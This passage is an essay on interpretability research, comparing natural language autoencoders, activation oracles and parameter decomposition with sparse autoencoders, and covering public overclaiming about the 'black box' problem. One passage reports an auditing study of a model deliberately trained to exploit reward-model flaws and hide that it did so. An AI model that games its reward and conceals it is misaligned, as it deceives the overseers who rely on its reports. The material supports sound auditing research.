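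The explanations also fail when certain combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces are removed. The researchers searched for the most damaging combinations and measured the change in the model's predictions on a scale where 0 means no change. The change was 0.83 with a 20-step search and 40.2 with a 320-step search. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, but they expected that much more robustness was possible.

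Parameter decomposition is promising, but its results come from a very small model. Work on SAEs may have delayed it, because Sharkey and Dan Braun spent years on SAEs before they built it. But they also learned from SAEs which faults to avoid, and a group that started decomposing weights in 2022 might have had to learn about those faults another way.

### Translating activations into text

Activation verbalisers, which Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, are one of several methods that translate activation vectors into text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about activation vectors and reported that these models matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods at auditing other models. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) found problems with the standard training data and suggested improvements.

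Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, or NLA, doesn't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The verbaliser turns an activation vector h into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Training reduces

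‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the reconstruction error of an SAE, with a text in place of the list of latents. The formula doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The reconstructions explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the vectors after this initial training, and 60 to 80 per cent after the main training.

The paper compares NLAs directly with SAEs. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in its reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents had to work out why the model behaved oddly. Agents with an NLA could succeed without seeing any training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the test. The SAEs had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that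 connected them.

The test favoured the NLA in some ways. The NLA began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained traces of the invented study. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the old rules undervalued. An NLA at a later layer never mentioned the reward model. Agents that could search the early training text, which contained the study, did well without an NLA and gained nothing from having one. The result is still bad for SAEs, because their defenders think SAEs are best suited to finding unexpected explanations.

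NLAs produce false claims, a serious fault that SAEs largely avoid. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which a model used the explanations to pick out the true account of an activation vector. The model chose correctly in all 320 comparisons where the alternatives described other vectors. When the alternative was a fluent account with one to four false claims, it chose correctly only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

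More training may not reduce false claims in the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased as the explanations became more useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reported that long training made some auditing results worse. The last two papers also propose changes that reduce the problem.

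The method also takes a lot of compute. The main NLA training for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and the NLA generates about 500 tokens to explain a single activation vector. Anthropic's researchers consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Once trained, SAEs take much less compute to run.

For these reasons, Anthropic has used the two methods together. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a faulty tool that returned 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's output suggested the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers then traced the influence of SAE latents and found that a latent for numbers ending in 91 had been active while the model read the problem.

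The NLA is the strongest candidate for a method that SAEs delayed. In 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design, which they called a Consistency Lens, but Anthropic did not publish its NLA until May 2026. In between, Anthropic's interpretability team put a lot of computing power into SAEs.

There are other explanations for the gap. An NLA needs a model that can learn to describe its own activation vectors, good starting summaries, and reinforcement learning on two full language models. These may have been out of reach in 2023, or too expensive to try. In 2024, another group published a method for answering questions about activation vectors, so the popularity of SAEs didn't stop all such work. Researchers could test whether an NLA was feasible in 2023 by training one on an open model from that year with only the tools then available. If it worked, that would suggest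 the delay was due to researchers' priorities.

### What SAE research gave back

Many of the people who built these alternatives had worked on SAEs first:

| Researcher | Earlier work on SAEs | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun | Conjecture's 2022 report | Parameter decomposition |
| Bart Bussmann | Matryoshka SAEs | Parameter decomposition |
| Adam Karvonen | *SAEBench* | Activation Oracles |
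| Subhash Kantamneni | Comparison with probes | Activation Oracles and NLAs |
| Samuel Marks | SHIFT | Activation Oracles and NLAs |
| Dan Mossing | Monitoring GPT-4o | NLAs |

Without SAEs, some of these researchers might have started on the alternatives sooner. But they also learned from SAEs how to handle activation vectors at scale and how a convincing explanation can turn out to be wrong. A fair account would credit SAEs only with what they wouldn't have learned from another method, and nobody can measure that.

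The reuse of SAE tools is easier to trace. Neuronpedia, which already hosted SAEs, added NLAs in May (Johnny Lin and David Chanin, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Bushnaq and colleagues compared their method with transcoders, which they trained using BatchTopK, a design from SAE research. Anthropic wrote in its own announcement, also titled *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that SAEs and related tools have "taught us a great deal", but that their results "don't speak for themselves" and need expert interpretation.

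The published failures are also a benefit of the investment, because a group that is considering training SAEs for a classifier can now read several careful comparisons first. Those comparisons would have been more useful in 2024, before so many people had started.

### Public expectations

In a 2023 statement to the US president, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, and presented this as a reason to trust open-source models. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack, who later called the claim "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread the statement. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had made the same claim at a US Senate forum and also admitted, when pressed, that it was untrue. After the 2023 statement,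 the firm also told the UK Parliament that AI models were no longer a mystery.

SAE researchers bear little of the blame for this. The firm didn't say which advances it meant, and it first made the claim before Anthropic had shown that SAEs worked on a large commercial model. Nanda publicly rejected it. Casper's complaint about sweeping claims applies better to how laboratories have advertised their own results. Anthropic presented NLAs to the public as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", while its researchers warned readers not to trust individual claims in that text. A policymaker who saw only the announcement could easily conclude that developers can now check what a model is thinking.

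Nobody has shown that such claims weakened a law or a safety test. They didn't settle the matter in the UK, at least, where a committee of MPs in 2024 still described the black box problem as perhaps the most far-reaching challenge in governing AI.
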